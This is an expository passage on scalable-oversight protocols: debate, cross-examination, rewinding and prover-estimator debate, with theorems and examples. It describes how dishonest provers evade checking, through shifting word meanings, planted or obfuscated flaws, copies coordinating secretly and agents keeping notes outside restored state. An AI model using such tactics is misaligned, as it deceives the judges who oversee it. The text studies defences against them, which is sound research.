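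Another limit is that the theorem is about a random oracle, whose table entries are independent coin tosses. Laboratory results are not independent, because similar molecules tend to behave similarly, and a protocol might use such regularities. The theorem arguably has little bearing on any particular physician or laboratory. It does apply to general methods, since a protocol that relativizes has to work with every oracle, including a random one. Anyone who wants privacy has to give up some of that generality and rely on special features of the computation or the oracle.

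The theorem also requires the honest opponent to run in polynomial time, because the new judge must run the opponent's program. Doubly efficient debate meets this condition. The theorem does not apply to the 2018 model, in which debaters have unlimited computing power. Privacy from such an opponent would mean little here anyway, since it could read all 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows and find the row of zeros without the prover's help.

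The theorem's proof uses completeness only against the honest opponent, so the theorem also applies to protocols that offer no protection against dishonest opponents.

### When the data have to come out

The theorem concerns what the opponent and the judge together know once the debate is over, so it doesn't require the opponent to receive the data at the start. For the table, the prover can keep the label secret until its last message and then announce it, after which the judge reads the row. This simple protocol is complete and sound, although the opponent contributes nothing. The proof also counts queries that the judge makes after the last message, while deciding on a verdict. The prover can therefore know more than everyone else throughout the debate, provided that this gap in knowledge closes before the judge decides.

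If the data arrive after the opponent's last turn, the judge has to check them alone, and the theorem does not measure that work. The work is manageable for a table with 100 columns, where one label takes 100 queries, but the expense log would require a thousand human rulings. The opponent can save the judge this work only if it gets the data while it still has a turn to object.

### If only one of them learns the data

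The theorem treats the opponent and the judge as a pair, so it leaves open whether one of them could stay uninformed. The rest of this discussion is inferred from the proof and goes beyond what Chiesa and colleagues establish.

The proof shows that the opponent and the judge cannot share the secret so that neither knows it. Giving each of them half of the row label fails because one of them has to query the oracle about that row, and the oracle answers only if the query contains the full label. Whoever makes the query therefore knows the witness. For the table, this means that at least one of the two learns the whole witness in almost every run where the claim is true.

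Suppose the judge checks the row. The prover sends the row's label to the judge over a private channel, the judge reads the row, and the opponent never finds out which row it was. This works when the judge is allowed to see the data, as when a regulator's own doctor reviews a medical file. It doesn't help an employee who needs to hide the data from an employer acting as judge. The judge also loses the help of an informed opponent, and so might have to do most of the checking alone in a long computation.

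Now suppose that only the opponent learns the label. The prover gives it to the opponent and gives the judge a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the label without revealing it. This prevents the opponent from later claiming that the prover named a different row. The opponent reads the row. If every entry is zero, an honest opponent raises no objection, and the judge accepts the claim without seeing the label. If some entry is 1, the opponent opens the commitment and names the column, and the judge confirms the error with one query. The judge then sees the label, although in the medical version it is a patient's file. The label is not a witness, since the row is not all zeros.

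This arrangement resembles a confidential audit, and it works only if the opponent can be trusted to report the error when the claim is false and to keep the data to itself when the claim is true. Ordinary debate needs an honest opponent only when the claim is false. Here, a dishonest opponent could unseal the data for a true claim and falsely allege an error. The judge would query the row, find a zero and rightly accept the claim, but would by then know the witness.

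If the opponent were forbidden to open the seal and could report only a column number, the label would stay hidden from the judge even if the opponent lied about an error. But the judge could not look up an entry without knowing its row, so the opponent would have the data to find an error but no way to prove it to the judge.

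## Keeping a debater from seeing other answers: cross-examination and rewinding

Some protocols deliberately withhold information from a debater to make its false claims easier to refute. A debater who doesn't know how the other side has replied, or what a copy of itself has already said, cannot adjust a false story to fit. Other missing information makes refutation harder, as when an opponent who cannot see the medical file has trouble refuting a false certificate.

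### A word that changes its meaning

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), a report on trial debates between people at OpenAI, describes how dishonest debaters used vague words to escape refutation. The debaters argued about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In the early free-form debates, even capable judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The team then introduced a stricter format in which each debater had to support their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and each new round dealt with a single disputed claim.

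This format made ambiguity a serious problem. One debate concerned an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent disputed the displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent disputed the overflow.

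The same trick works in the fitness case. Suppose the prover argues that the employee has had no recent seizures and is therefore fit to work at heights. When the opponent quotes the neurologist's letter about last spring, the prover says that "recent" means within the past month. If the opponent objects that a month without seizures is too short, the prover says that "recent" means within the past year. The first definition makes the premise true and the second makes the conclusion follow from it, but no single definition does both.

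If a word has only two possible meanings, the opponent can ask which one applies. In harder debates, explaining a concept fully takes more text than the judge can read, so some ambiguity remains whatever the opponent asks. The judge can't rule against every vague statement either, because honest debaters also have to be brief.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the reply

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater picks an earlier statement and asks a question of up to 200 characters about it. The question goes to a copy of the debater who wrote the statement, in the state that debater was in just after writing it, so the copy knows nothing about what happened later. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge has little extra to read.

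Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where there are four primes but the dishonest debater claims five. The dishonest debater can reach five by counting three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7), which counts 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That leaves only 7, so the honest debater disputes the count of two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the ranges overlap and that their counts don't add up to the total.

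If copies of a dishonest debater all give the same meaning, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If their answers vary, the opponent shows the judge two that conflict. For example, if the copies give one meaning 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, ten questions will produce both meanings in about 97% of cases. A debater who won't say whether a claim is true can't rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal.

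Repeated questioning also puts honest debaters at some risk. If an honest copy misspeaks 5% of the time, a dishonest questioner who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

Cross-examination makes the prover commit to a claim but doesn't give the opponent the evidence to refute it. In the fitness case, a copy might answer that "recent" means within the past year. An opponent with the file can then quote the neurologist's letter, but one without it still doesn't know that the claim is false, despite knowing exactly what the prover is claiming.

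### Human stand-ins and readers' objections

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the point the question was about. The other debater confirms the answer, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has shaped an answer about an earlier point in the debate to fit what came after it, she challenges the answer. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to that point and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate, sees both answers without names, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues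 had not tested this version.

Readers who commented on the write-up found several weaknesses. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose gains by issuing a challenge, even if a wrong guess means defeat. A challenge also leaks context, because the challenger's partner gets to read the whole debate. If Alice's team is dishonest and has given two conflicting answers, she could issue a challenge just to let her partner know which one to stick to. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

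One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions, with a team losing outright if its two members answer differently. A dishonest team could exploit this rule by asking something so obscure that honest partners would disagree, and by agreeing to always answer "yes" themselves. Randomly reversing the wording of questions would make that agreement less useful, unless the partners could tell which questions had been reversed.

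With AI debaters, the judge can see what the copy answered, so nobody has to guess. However, the wording of a question may still give the copy hints about what has happened since it was saved.

### When the oracle's answers are random

Separate copies are also useful when people disagree about the answer to a question. The basic doubly efficient protocol assumes that the oracle always answers the same question the same way, so the opponent can compare the prover's record with its own run of the procedure. Human judgement may not meet this assumption. In the review of caffeine studies, three-quarters of raters might say that a particular study has a clear methodological flaw, and the rest might disagree. Two honest runs of the review could then differ, and no single record would be correct.

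Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by treating each oracle answer as an independent random draw. The procedure *M* then accepts the question *x* with some probability. The prover claims that this probability is at least 2/3, and the protocol has to distinguish such cases from those where it is below 1/3. The debaters produce one random run of *M* together, entry by entry:

1. The prover states a probability *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> that entry *t* is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
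2. The prover asks a separate copy of the opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. The opponent asks a separate copy of the prover for another.
3. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is at most *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub>, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The opponent can stop the debate and challenge this entry, or let it continue.
5. If the opponent challenges, the judge draws *r* samples of the entry and computes the fraction that are 1. For an oracle question, this means asking the oracle *r* times. The prover loses if the fraction differs from *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> by 1/(4*d*) or more, and otherwise wins.
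6. If the opponent never challenges, the last entry is the verdict.

Suppose the prover states a probability of 0.75 and the copies return 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and its fractional part, 0.43, is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. As long as one number is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it, the fractional part of the sum is uniformly random too. An honest debater can therefore guarantee a fair draw even if the other side's number isn't random.

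The guarantee fails if one copy learns the other's number. If the prover's copy knew that the opponent's copy had returned 0.62, it could return 0.50, which leaves 0.12 and makes the entry 1. The prover could rig every entry this way while stating only correct probabilities, so the opponent would have no false statement to challenge.

Papers use the term "cross-examination" differently. Holland and colleagues call the opponent the "cross-examiner" because it can challenge the prover's probabilities, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues include questioning separate copies in cross-examination. The random numbers in step 2 depend on separate copies, but the challenge in step 4 does not.

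### Small errors and the Lipschitz condition

The judge's test lets small errors through. If the prover shades thousands of probabilities slightly in its own favour, the errors may add up to a different verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz, which limits how strongly the final answer can depend on the oracle's probabilities. For any other oracle *f*′, and for every question *x*,

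|Pr[*M*<sup>*f*</sup>(*x*) = 1] − Pr[*M*<sup>*f*′</sup>(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering 1 to any one question. When *K* = 1, changing every answer's probability by at most one percentage point changes the chance of acceptance by less than one point.

The paper sets *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉, meaning 150*K* rounded up, and *r* = 192*d*<sup>2</sup> log 100. For *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance 1/(4*d*) is 1/600. With the natural logarithm,

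*r* = 192 × 150<sup>2</sup> × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge would need almost 20 million human rulings on a single disputed question. This number is a constant in the theorem because it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but no one could collect that many rulings in practice. Better constants would help only up to a point, because when people split evenly on a question, the standard error of the observed fraction is still 1/600 after 90,000 rulings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The Lean version takes its random numbers from an outside source and has different constants, and they advise readers to trust those constants if in doubt.

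The number of samples grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so how useful the protocol is depends on the task. Suppose a procedure takes a majority vote over 1,000 questions, each of which gets a "yes" with probability 3/4. The probabilities would have to fall by about 1/4 to put the majority in doubt, and *K* is at most 4. If instead all 1,000 answers must be "yes", and each is almost certain to be, lowering each probability by one percentage point would nearly always change the result. *K* is then about 1,000, and the formula requires about 20 trillion samples, compared with 1,000 for asking each question once.

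In general, the protocol saves work on long computations only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Even then, the theorem guarantees the correct side only a 3/5 chance of winning each debate. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this chance, but may require more rulings. The tolerance also leaves the prover some freedom in what it reports, and Holland and colleagues show that the prover can use this freedom to pass other information to the judge.

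### What hidden messages add in complexity theory

Ordinary debate can solve any problem in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a solution may be exponentially long, which is too long to write out in a debate.

When a computation's memory is too large to describe to the judge, the prover in the halving protocol can give only a vague summary of it at each midpoint. Many exact states may fit the summary and the first half of the computation, and many others the summary and the second half, even if no state fits both halves. The opponent then can't tell which half to dispute.

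Saving copies of the debater at the start of the debate removes this freedom. The opponent can ask a copy for any single bit of the memory at any step, and the copy's answer cannot depend on what has happened in the debate since. If the copies usually agree, their answers together define a complete record that nobody has to write out. The opponent finds a false step in this record, and the judge sees only the few bits involved in that step.

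This argument assumes that the opponent already knows how the prover's copies would answer, because the opponent could not ask about exponentially many bits. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by making the debaters copies of each other, so that each knows what the other knows, but it fails if the prover has a private file. The method hides the debate from the copies but still requires an opponent as well informed as the prover.

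In a multi-prover proof, several provers argue for the same claim, with no opponent. They may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the judge starts asking questions. The theorem MIP = NEXP shows that a fast judge can use such provers to settle every problem in NEXP. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that this theorem fails for some oracles, so it doesn't cover computations that call on human judgement.

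In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Kilian studied competing provers in a model where the judge can hide each prover's messages from the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Feige and Kilian's result as a way to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a single prover needs. The proof uses algebra that does not carry over to arbitrary oracles.

| Setting | What the judge can settle | Does the result hold for any oracle? |
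|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | No |
| Separated provers on the same side | NEXP | No |
| Debate with every message open | PSPACE | Yes |
| Feige and Kilian's competing provers | PSPACE in fewer rounds | Their proof does not extend to every oracle |
| Debate with cross-examination and unlimited computing power | NEXP | Probably, if oracle questions are short, since the judge only checks single steps |
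| Doubly efficient debate with cross-examination | Computations of polynomial length | Yes, given the Lipschitz condition if answers are random |

The "probably" in the table is an inference from how the argument works, and Barnes and colleagues do not make this claim.

### Restoring a saved state

A judge that controls the computer running the prover can question many copies without starting each one separately. The judge saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. The restored prover has no memory of the earlier questions, so its answer can't depend on them. Guan and colleagues call this kind of protocol a *rewindable interactive proof*.

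Their protocol has no opponent and does not assume that any AI system is truthful. It starts with a claim about the output of a computation that consults an oracle:

1. The prover records an answer to every oracle question in the computation, along with the results of all the other steps. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two valid records differ in many places.
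2. The judge saves the prover's state. Whenever it wants to read one symbol of the encoded record, it restores this state and asks for that symbol.
3. The judge uses a small number of symbols to check that the recorded steps lead to the claimed output.
4. The judge picks some oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and compares them with the real oracle's answers.

Rewinding fixes the answer to each possible question from the moment the judge saves the state, as if the prover had written everything down. A dishonest prover therefore can't make up a record to suit the symbols the judge asks for, and the judge doesn't need the whole record or a cryptographic commitment to it. The random comparison in step 4 works only for robust computations, in which a false output requires more than some fraction ε of the oracle answers to be wrong.

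Rewinding and questioning separated provers are equally powerful in principle, since each can imitate the other, but rewinding can be far more efficient. To imitate rewinding with two provers, the judge asks one prover all the questions, repeats a randomly chosen question to the other, and rejects if the answers differ. Suppose a protocol asks 100 questions and lets a false claim pass at most a third of the time. Rewinding keeps that limit, but the two-prover version raises it to about 99.3%, because the repeated question usually misses a single inconsistent answer among the 100.

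Chiesa and colleagues' theorem on hidden data still holds when the judge can rewind the prover. Their cheating prover runs the honest prover's program, which gives consistent answers however often the judge rewinds it. The judge still has to ask the oracle about the overwritten row, which reveals the label. Their proof considers ordinary interaction, so extending it to rewinding is an inference.

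### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the computing resources their protocol used on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six bright pixels of an image. It was right for 59.4% of random pixel selections. The computation ran the classifier on many such selections from one image and tested whether a majority of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of selections ranged from 2<sup>8</sup> (256) to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million).

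The judge needed a median of about 76 oracle queries across this range. At the largest size the median was 80, about 840,000 times fewer than the whole computation would need. The number hardly changed because it depends on ε, which stayed near 0.31. If 31% of the recorded answers must be false, a random check misses the lie 69% of the time, and the chance that about 76 checks all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

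The judge ran faster than direct evaluation only on computations with at least about seven million selections, and at the largest size it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. In these comparisons, oracle answers are entries in a table that a computer can look up almost instantly. If each answer required running a large model or asking a person, the judge would save time on much smaller computations.

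The experiment measured how much work the protocol takes, but did not test whether it catches lies. The reported runs used honest provers, and the error rate comes from the proof. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the smallest computation was sufficiently robust, with an ε of at least 1/8. They acknowledge that the judge could have estimated these majorities without a prover by looking at about as many random selections. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but they did not test such cases.

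A separate comparison without an oracle used an existing proof system called Flock. Replacing Flock's cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. The measurements don't include the time needed to save and restore the prover, although copying the state of a large AI model takes time.

### Memory and coordination

Guan and colleagues state that rewinding fails if the prover can store information outside the state that the judge restores. An AI agent with access to a file or a web service could write down the judge's first question and read the note after the judge restores its state. Its next answer could then depend on the earlier question. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers, or the same question could get a different answer after each restoration.

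Separate copies can safely agree on a strategy before the questioning begins. The judge wants a fixed strategy because it gives each question one answer that the opponent can examine. Communication after the questioning begins is dangerous because a copy that learns which part of the argument the opponent has attacked can choose the meaning that defends that part, so the questioning exposes nothing.

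Barnes and colleagues worried that even copies without a private channel might behave strangely under training. A dishonest debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, but any rule they could use to coordinate is also known to the other team. If one team settles on rock, the other can predict this and settle on paper, which the first team can predict in turn. Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no stable set of strategies for the same reason. A secret signal would let teammates coordinate, but it would also let a dishonest debater's copies give consistent answers that the opponent couldn't predict.

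## Flaws that one debater, or neither, can locate

Two debaters can hold the same documents and still differ in what they can find in them. Suppose the employee's file contains brain recordings from 100 nights, each taking hours to interpret, and the prover claims that none shows a seizure when one does. The prover may have found that recording and concealed it, or neither debater may have found it. In both cases the opponent can't name the night, but a protocol could reveal the seizure only in the first, because it can only bring out what at least one debater knows.

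### A flaw that the prover planted

A prover that knows which of its steps is false will try to protect that step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) relies on cross-examination to force the prover either to commit to the false step or to contradict itself. For example, a prover might plan to explain away the seizure on night 37 as a loose electrode, but only if someone asks about that night. Cross-examination puts the question to a copy of the prover that doesn't know which night is in dispute, so the copy can't tell when to use the excuse.

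This works only if the opponent recognises the false statement once its meaning is fixed, but a prover can plant a flaw that the opponent would not recognise. Suppose the prover secretly multiplies two large primes to get a number *N*. It then divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into 100 ranges, claims that none of them contains a factor of *N*, and concludes that *N* is prime. The opponent can quickly test whether *N* is prime and learn that it is not, so at least one of the 100 claims must be false. To find out which one, the opponent would have to factor *N*, and no known method does that in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. Every copy of the prover can repeat the same precise claims. To refute them, the opponent would need to see the private reasoning in which the prover chose the primes.

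### A flaw that neither debater can find

If somebody else supplies *N*, the prover doesn't know the factors either, but it can make the same 100 claims just as easily. Cross-examination then reveals nothing, because the copies agree with each other and know no more than the opponent.

Barnes and Christiano use the term *obfuscated argument* for a case where both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The error lies in a few steps, and the argument has too many to search. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

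The problem arose in the team's human debates about physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument with a hard-to-locate mistake for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of statements in which the lower statements support the higher ones. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and the only evident way to find it was to examine every statement.

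The honest arguments were also long. Two honest trees had about 30 statements each when less than half of the tree was written out. To side with the honest debater on a final statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

These examples show that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments, but not how often such arguments would make a debate fail. According to a reply under the post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates because dishonest debaters already had easier ones, such as ambiguity.

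### Spreading one error over many statements

In a general recipe described by Barnes and Christiano, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer, then defends each statement in the same way.

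Their example from formal logic shows how this hides the error. Let *F* be the false claim, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be statements that both debaters consider as uncertain as a coin toss. The debater claims *A*, and claims that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, the implication fails, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the implication holds automatically, since logic counts any implication with a false premise as true. The debater then supports *A* with statements 1 and 2, and "*A* implies *F*" with statements 3 and 4:

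1. *B* implies *A*.
2. If *B* implies *A*, then *A*.
3. *C* implies that *A* implies *F*.
4. If *C* implies that *A* implies *F*, then *A* implies *F*.

| *A* | The other statement that matters | The only false statement in the list |
|---|---|---|
| True | *C* is true | 3 |
| True | *C* is false | 4 |
| False | *B* is true | 1 |
| False | *B* is false | 2 |

Each statement has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. After seven rounds of splitting there are 128 statements, still with exactly one false, so each is more than 99% likely to be true. An opponent who has to choose a branch at every split has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching the false statement. In a real debate the subclaims would be substantive, relevant claims that an honest debater might make.

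### What 99% confidence in each step implies

Return to the 100 recordings, and suppose that both debaters believe of each one, with 99% confidence, that it shows no seizure. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 statements are true is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

An argument with about 100 steps can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is nearly certain. If errors in the steps are independent, each step must be about 99.9% certain for the conclusion to be 90% certain.

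The errors need not be independent. Suppose both debaters infer from the employee's daytime symptoms that there was exactly one seizure, but have no idea which night it happened. Each recording is still 99% likely to be clear, but the chance that all 100 are clear is zero. Or suppose the only doubt is whether the technician set up the machine correctly, and a mistake would have hidden a seizure on every night. The chance that all 100 statements are true is then 99%. So 99% confidence in each step is compatible with anything from 0% to 99% confidence in the conclusion.

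An obfuscated argument is the 0% case. An opponent who must name one bad recording at random is right once in 100 attempts.

### The same doubt about an honest argument

Now suppose there was no seizure and the prover truthfully says so. A dishonest opponent can still claim that one of the recordings shows a seizure but that it can't tell which one. The judge interprets ten recordings at random and finds them all clear. This result was certain if the prover is right and had a 90% chance if the opponent is right. After interpreting ten recordings, a judge who started at even odds should still be only about 53% confident in the prover.

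In the earlier trial debates, Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. Obfuscated arguments win under that rule. If the judge instead accepts the general complaint that something must be wrong somewhere, an honest argument will lose whenever it is long and depends on every step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the near-symmetry with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that known methods cannot factor in practice. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Each side can say, "I don't know which of your steps is wrong, but one of them must be." A step the judge inspects will always be correct in the honest proof and almost always correct in the dishonest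 argument.

They don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence that there isn't one. In general, an honest debater can win if it convinces the judge that an opponent would have found any flaw. But an expert's confidence may come from having seen thousands of similar cases, which is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

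Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could probably trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. Such an argument has to be short, or fail only if many of its steps are wrong. Doubly efficient debate avoids this problem by having the prover write out the whole argument. It therefore can't handle arguments too long to write out, which debate was meant to handle by exploring only one branch of a tree. The 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate assumes a protocol without this problem.

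### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

The intended protocol in the safety case is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in June 2025. Three further authors later found an error in its main theorem and corrected it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version.

The opponent, now called the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each step is true, rather than find a false step. The prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities. The protocol allows *d* successive splits and uses a number *r* below 1 to set the size of the rewards.

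1. The prover says whether the original claim is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is. A random draw with that probability produces "true" or "false", and the prover earns *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup> if the draw agrees with its answer.
2. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability is too low or too high, or declares it about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
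3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule that connects the subclaims to the claim determines whether the claim is true in that combination.
4. This settles the bet. Count "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of splits left, including this one. If it said "too high", it receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
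5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After the last split, the prover bets once more and the judge rules on the remaining subclaim. The ruling settles this bet at full value.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Since *r* is below 1, later bets are worth more than earlier ones. If the estimator gives a false probability early, it must either contradict itself later, which the prover can bet on, or keep up the falsehood until the judge rules. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the ruling, so the prover cannot tailor it to its bet.

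### Five debates about a seizure

In a debate with a single split and *r* = 2/3, the opening reward is worth (2/3)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.44, a bet on the split is worth up to 0.67, and a bet on the judge's ruling is worth up to 1.

The prover claims, truthfully, that the employee had no seizure last year. It cites a neurologist's review, a pharmacy record and a medical examination for a driving licence. The claim counts as true if at least two of the three support it, and all three do. An honest estimator puts every probability at 100%. The prover earns 0.44 at the start and nothing from its bets.

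Suppose the estimator lies and gives the claim a probability of 0%. The prover gets no opening reward and bets that 0% is too low. If the estimator then admits that all three sources support the claim, the prover wins 2/3 × (1 − 0), or 0.67. The estimator could instead stay consistent with its 0% by saying that exactly two of the sources are unfavourable, with every pair equally likely. This gives each source a 1 in 3 chance of supporting the claim. The prover picks any source and bets that 1/3 is too low, the judge finds that the source supports the claim, and the prover wins 1 − 1/3, which is also 0.67. The estimator loses more with either lie than it would have by telling the truth.

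Now let the prover argue from the 100 recordings, all of which must be clear. Suppose one of them shows a seizure and neither debater knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is bad and that each is equally likely to be the one. That makes the claim 0% likely and each recording 99% likely to be clear. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover wins nothing until the final bet. If it picks a recording and says that 99% is too high, it wins 0.99 once in 100 debates and loses 0.01 in the others. Its expected gain is

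0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.

| The prover's argument | The facts | The estimator's position | Prover's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three sources are enough | All three support the claim | The claim is true | 0.44 |
| Two of three sources are enough | All three support the claim | The claim is false | 0.67 |
| All 100 recordings must be clear | One seizure, and neither debater can find it | One recording is bad, location unknown | 0 |
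| All 100 recordings must be clear | One seizure, and only the prover knows where | One recording is bad, location unknown | 0.99 |
| All 100 recordings must be clear | No seizure | One recording is bad, location unknown | 0.01 |

The third row is what the protocol was designed to achieve, since an obfuscated argument now earns the liar nothing. The last two rows show where it needs further assumptions. (A real debate would split the recordings over several rounds, because an estimator cannot list probabilities for 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.)

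### If only the prover knows where the flaw is

In the fourth row, the prover bets against the recording it knows is bad and earns 0.99, more than it could by telling the truth. A reader asked about exactly this case in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol. Irving answered that the prover and estimator are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, with access to the same heuristics. If the estimator can also see the prover's thoughts or context, he expects that the prover cannot hide things from it. He accepted that this fails when the prover is a much stronger or very different model, and concluded that "you need some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where A is the prover and B is the estimator.

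The theorem includes this condition by letting the estimator run the prover's program as often as it needs. Roughly, the estimator can give the program a draft that assigns every recording a probability of 99% and see that the prover would bet against night 37. Because the prover reveals its secret by using it to win, the estimator can then lower the probability for night 37 until the bet is no longer profitable.

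The proof constructs the estimator through a series of such corrections. Developers could not carry out this construction, because each correction requires the correct answers, and nobody has those for the questions that debate is meant to settle. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists. Training would have to find it, or one like it, by other means.

### The stability condition

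In the last row of the table, an honest prover makes a true claim and knows that every recording is clear, but it earns only 0.01, almost the same as a liar. The estimator can reject the whole argument while being wrong by only one percentage point about each recording, so the prover can win very little by betting against its estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments from their guarantee by requiring *ρ-stability*. Take the true answers to all the subclaims, and change them at random in any way that gives each answer a probability of at most ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

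Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ · ε.

For the three medical sources, ρ is 1.5. For the 100 clear recordings, ρ is 100, because when one recording is chosen at random and changed, each has a 1/100 chance of being the one changed, but the conclusion always changes.

The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If we choose that quarter at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the majority always changes, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

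The 2026 correction changed this definition. The earlier version limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to other subclaims, and the proof failed. The new version limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. As in the example of the 100 recordings, those overall probabilities can each be 99% while the conclusion has any probability from 0% to 99%. The new condition therefore has to hold however the errors are related.

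### What the theorems guarantee

The rules set *r* to 1/ρ. The main theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness*: suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable. It then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- *Soundness*: for every prover there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most *P*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η, where *P* is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes.

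Completeness allows the conditions to fail on a small share of questions. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may deprive an honest prover of its reward but will not help a dishonest one.

Together, the two parts mean that a prover that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 90% of what a fully honest prover could earn, so it gains by becoming more honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about the outcome of training: if the prover chooses its strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can, then in every equilibrium the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly. The value of ε depends on how rarely the conditions fail and how close to optimal both sides play.

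The guarantee is about average rewards and doesn't ensure that the judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. It is therefore more useful for training a system than for deciding whether to accept one fitness certificate.

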